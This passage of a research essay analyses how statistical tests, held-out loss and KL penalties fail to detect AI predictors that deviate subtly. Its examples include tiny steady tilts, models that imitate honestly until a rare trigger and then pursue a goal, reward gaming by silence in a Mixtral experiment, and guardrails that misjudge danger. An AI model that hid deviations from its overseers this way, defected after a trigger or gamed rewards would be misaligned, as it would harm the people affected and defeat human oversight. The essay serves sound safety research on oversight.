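At a 5% false-positive rate, the best test of one such text has a power of 52.5%. It catches every text in which the harm occurs and does no better than chance on the rest. Even the best test therefore can't detect the deviation from the text that precedes the harmful choice. The normal approximation, which uses only the total of 6.2 nats, would give a power of 97%.

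A tester with access to the full probabilities could do better. In the context of the decision, the model gives the harmful option 500,000 times its honest probability, a gap large enough to detect with even a rough reference model. That option's probability might be one in 100,000 in one honest run and one in ten million in another, but neither is close to 50%. However, the tester would have to find that context, and a random sample of 1,000 contexts from the million has a 0.1% chance of including it.

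The deviation would raise the training loss by even less than the 6.2 nats. On text that follows the honest distribution, the harmful option almost never appears, so the deviating model's loss rises only because it gives the harmless option a probability of 50% instead of nearly 100%. This adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss at one token in a million.

If the event can recur, the tester can detect the deviation by counting occurrences, but only by letting some harm happen. Doubling a 1% risk takes roughly 900 opportunities to detect with 80% power. By then, about 18 harmful events have occurred, nine more than honest prediction would have produced. The count is about the same for any rare event whose probability doubles, though a rarer event takes longer to reach it. Finding the problem may justify nine extra bad restaurant recommendations, but not nine extra industrial accidents.

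### A steady tilt

The opposite case is a deviation that is never large. Suppose that once every 500 tokens a model makes a two-way choice, such as which of two products to mention first, and gives one option 51% where honest prediction gives 50%. Each choice adds 0.0002 nats to the expected loss, an average of 0.0000004 nats per token.

A service that wrote ten billion tokens a day would make 20 million of these choices, and the tilt would change about 200,000 of them. The ideal test needs about 15,000 choices, or 8 million tokens, less than 0.1% of one day's output. A tester with a list of 10,000 candidate tilts would need about 35 million tokens, and one who had to allow for any combination of 10,000 directions would need about 450 million. These figures all assume that the tester knows the honest probabilities.

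Held-out loss is far too coarse to detect the tilt. Honest runs vary enough in loss that the smallest detectable shift is about 0.009 nats, roughly 20,000 times the rise the tilt would cause. Even a tester who knew an honest model's exact loss would have to score about 200 trillion tokens, and the cross term between the tilt and the model's ordinary errors could be 1,000 times as large as that rise.

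The KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, but the expected number of changed choices grows only in proportion to the shift. A process could therefore change the same number of choices with less total divergence by making smaller shifts across more tokens. The table shows this for 10,000 changed choices.

| Two-way choices | Shift in each, from 50% | Total KL (nats) | Power of the best test at 5% false positives |
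|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 point | 200 | over 99.9% |
| 10 million | 0.1 points | 20 | over 99.9% |
| 100 million | 0.01 points | 2 | 64% |
| 1 billion | 0.001 points | 0.2 | 16% |
| 10 billion | 0.0001 points | 0.02 | 7% |

Whether the last two rows describe a harmful deviation depends on how the harm adds up. Over a billion choices, chance moves the count by about 16,000 in either direction. If harm occurs only when the count passes some threshold, an extra 10,000 matters no more than ordinary chance variation, and the event-probability bound limits how much more likely the count is to pass the threshold. If each changed choice hurts a different person, the deviation hurts 10,000 more people on average, even though nobody could detect it from the text.

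### How cheaply can a model pursue a goal?

The event bound gives the least divergence that an outcome could require, but a realistic model might not be able to produce the outcome with so little. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn rewards. Developers often start from a model trained to predict human text and penalize KL divergence from it, hoping to stop the new model from doing anything a person would be very unlikely to do.

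Cohen and his colleagues analyze an idealized predictor that assigns a weight to every computer program that could predict a person's next action. A program of length L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs start with more weight. The predictor then adjusts the weights according to how well each program has predicted so far.

Their theorem concerns any goal and any event that has never happened before. When the event occurs, some policy comes as close as desired to the best achievable score on the goal, while its total KL divergence from the predictor stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on Δ, the number of extra bits needed to describe the goal, the event and the target score, plus a constant. It does not depend on how long the policy goes on acting. The proof runs as follows:

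1. For each program in the predictor, write a second one that copies it until the event occurs, and from then on follows the high-scoring policy.
2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. Until the event, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event occurs, the switching programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
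5. The predictor therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The log-ratio can never exceed Δ log 2, and neither can its average, the total KL divergence.

(The theorem as printed divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies by it, which gives a looser limit.)

If Δ were 1,000 bits, the total would be at most 693 nats. Over a billion actions, that is an average of less than 0.0000007 nats per action. More training data barely helps, because it only uses up simple events. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The policy can also imitate perfectly while it waits, which adds nothing to the total. A tester reading its output would see no evidence before the event and possibly a great deal soon after it.

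They also show that small divergences do not combine the way distances do. Suppose that people never take a certain action, and that the predictor and the new model both take it with the same tiny probability. The new model has no divergence from the predictor, and the people's divergence from the predictor is tiny, but the new model's divergence from the people is infinite. For the same reason, showing that a tested model and honest prediction are both close to a reference model does not show that the tested model is close to honest prediction.

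The theorem concerns an idealized predictor that no computer can run exactly, and it shows only that a policy with a small KL divergence exists, not that training would find it. Cohen and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and a second program rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation, measured from Mixtral's predictions for the teacher.

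With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both sides were silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so most of the divergence came in the first few replies and continuing the pattern added very little. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the unmodified Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time.

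Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations without raising the KL budget, which halved the divergence per token. Empty replies became more frequent for the 20-nat agents and stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat ones. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think in terms of total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

The experiment supports one part of the argument, that a policy can switch to a simple pattern with little total divergence. It doesn't confirm that high-scoring policies are simple in general, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The deviations were also large for a detection test. Ten nats over 256 tokens is 0.04 nats per token, which the ideal test could detect in about 80 tokens.

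### Asking for help when predictions disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) suggest replacing the ordinary predictor with a more cautious imitator, which learns from a human demonstrator and defers to the demonstrator when it is uncertain. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the models' probabilities differ, these minimums add up to less than one, and the leftover is the probability that the imitator lets the demonstrator choose.

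In this setting, an inner agent would be one of the candidate models, predicting well until it had a chance to do damage. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator is never more likely to take a given action itself than the demonstrator would be. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays in the set with high probability if the threshold for inclusion is low enough, and that requests for help become rare over time.

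Events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator provably remain unlikely under the imitator, but the numerical bound is extremely weak. In a toy example, an imitator with about half a million candidate models recommends restaurants to a travel agency's clients, who quit if the recommendations are clearly wrong. Here the formula gives a bound below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−6×10¹⁶). In practice, the imitator did far better than the bound guarantees. No client quit in 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run.

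This method takes a long time to rule out models that deviate only slightly from the true one. Suppose the true model gives two actions 50% each and a rival gives them 51% and 49%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 50% and 49%, and asks for help the remaining 1% of the time. Each answer provides, on average, only 0.0002 nats of evidence against the rival. The toy example drops a model when its weight is about 10¹⁴ times smaller than that of the leading models. If the two models start with equal weight, dropping the rival takes about 160,000 answers, spread over 16 million steps. In general, the number of steps needed to drop a rival that shifts the probabilities by s is proportional to 1/s³, which fits the theorem's limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking.

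Cohen presented the work on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). The researchers Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy questioned how many requests for help such a method would need. In the comments on the post, Christiano described a case with many bad hypotheses in which a different one contradicts the right answer at each decision. The imitator would have to ask for help every time, so the number of requests would grow in inverse proportion to the true hypothesis's prior probability.

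In reply, Kosoy sketched a better rule for a simplified case in which every hypothesis predicts 0 or 1 with certainty. Let δ be a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and ε an upper limit on the combined weight of all the malign ones. The predictor adds up the weight behind each answer, counting only hypotheses that have made no mistakes so far. If one answer leads by more than ε, the malign hypotheses cannot have decided the result, so the predictor gives that answer. It also answers if all the surviving hypotheses agree. Otherwise it asks. Early requests each remove about half of the remaining weight, and later ones each remove at least one hypothesis, so the total number of requests is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

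Christiano agreed that this settled the question for deterministic people. For people who act partly at random, where treachery can take the form of "small stochastic shifts", he expected the number of requests to be around ε²/δ² but gave no proof. If the malign hypotheses had 1,000 times the weight of the true one, that would be about a million requests instead of about a thousand. The square is plausible because the number of samples needed to detect a shift grows with the inverse square of its size.

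Cohen was less sure that the result would carry over. When every prediction is 0 or 1, errors that tend to zero must eventually stop, but probabilities can tend to zero while their sum grows without limit. Cohen noted that this sometimes causes trouble, though perhaps not here. A small shift that shrinks slowly enough could therefore keep adding to the total harm. Cohen also told Christiano that the KL bound in the paper does not approach zero, no matter how much data the imitator has.

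The larger dispute was over the ratio ε/δ. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that it was 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make either number of requests impossible. Cohen guessed that the honest model would be simpler, because a treacherous model has to work out the truth and also decide when to betray it. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines. For example, the shortest description of a person might be a program that first generates the code for simulating that person and then runs it.

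### Are dangerous predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues address the same worry by arguing that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor in the first place, rather than by trying to outvote malign hypotheses. A guardrail in their system withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. To cause harm, the predictor therefore has to underestimate the danger. They consider only harms that require many such errors or very large ones.

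They divide predictors into loss bands, narrow ranges of the training loss, which in their system measures disagreement with the honest answers. Within each band, some fraction of randomly initialized predictors is dangerous. The largest such fraction in any band is R_shell. Training may raise the fraction within a band, and C_bad is a limit on the factor by which it does so. Their theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

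The dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, so its average over bands is too. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are both small.

For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues describe a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. For this to happen, the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10^(−20,000). They offer this figure only to convey the scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. For C_bad, they rely on a training process that never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Such training gives dangerous predictors no direct advantage, though it could still favor some feature that happens to correlate with danger.

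The example's weakest point is its assumption that the errors are independent. A single cause, such as a habit of rating emotional manipulation as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors had that habit, the dangerous fraction would be 1%. An inner agent would be another such cause. Bengio and colleagues accept in their appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors can vary freely with little increase in loss.

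The formula for the simplest case shows how sensitive the result is to the share of error that harm requires. Suppose a predictor's errors can point in a million independent directions, and 10,000 of these matter for the harm. Random errors would have about 1% of their squared size in the harmful directions. If a predictor is dangerous only when that share reaches 2%, fewer than one in 10⁸⁵⁰ predictors are dangerous. If 1.01% is enough, about a quarter are. The argument is therefore strong for harms that require a heavy concentration of errors, but weak for harms that a slight tilt can cause over many predictions.

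The work by Cohen and colleagues suggests another way of counting, although Bengio and Cohen helped write both papers. A fraction of 10^(−20,000) corresponds to about 66,000 bits of description. Under a prior that favors short programs, "answer honestly until a certain event, then serve this goal" needs only enough bits to describe the event and the goal, however many answers it coordinates. At 1,000 bits, its weight would be about 10^(−300), still tiny but far larger. The rarity of coordinated deviations therefore depends on whether networks behave more like random collections of errors or like short programs, and neither paper settles this. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 essay, adds that a rich space of hypotheses contains malign optimizers even if they are a small fraction of it, so much depends on how training selects among hypotheses.

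Measuring the overall loss would not reliably reveal a harmful deviation. If honest runs differ by several thousandths of a nat, a range wide enough to include them can also include a model with the steady tilt of 0.0000004 nats per token. Large errors can also go undetected if they are rare. Suppose the honest probability of harm is 50% and the predictor puts it at one in a million. Under the usual log loss, that error adds 6.2 nats to the loss on that question. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions a minimum share of the weight. If a million such questions equally shared 1% of the training weight, the error would raise the overall loss by 0.00000006 nats.

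Bengio and colleagues say that R_shell and C_bad cannot be computed directly in practice. They suggest that researchers search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors, and check whether features visible to the training process, such as the size of the gradients, predict which models are dangerous. Finding many dangerous models would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but they accept that a failed search could not prove it. If researchers trained n models independently and found none dangerous, they could be 95% confident only that training produces a dangerous one less than 3/n of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take three million training runs and a test that could recognize every dangerous model.
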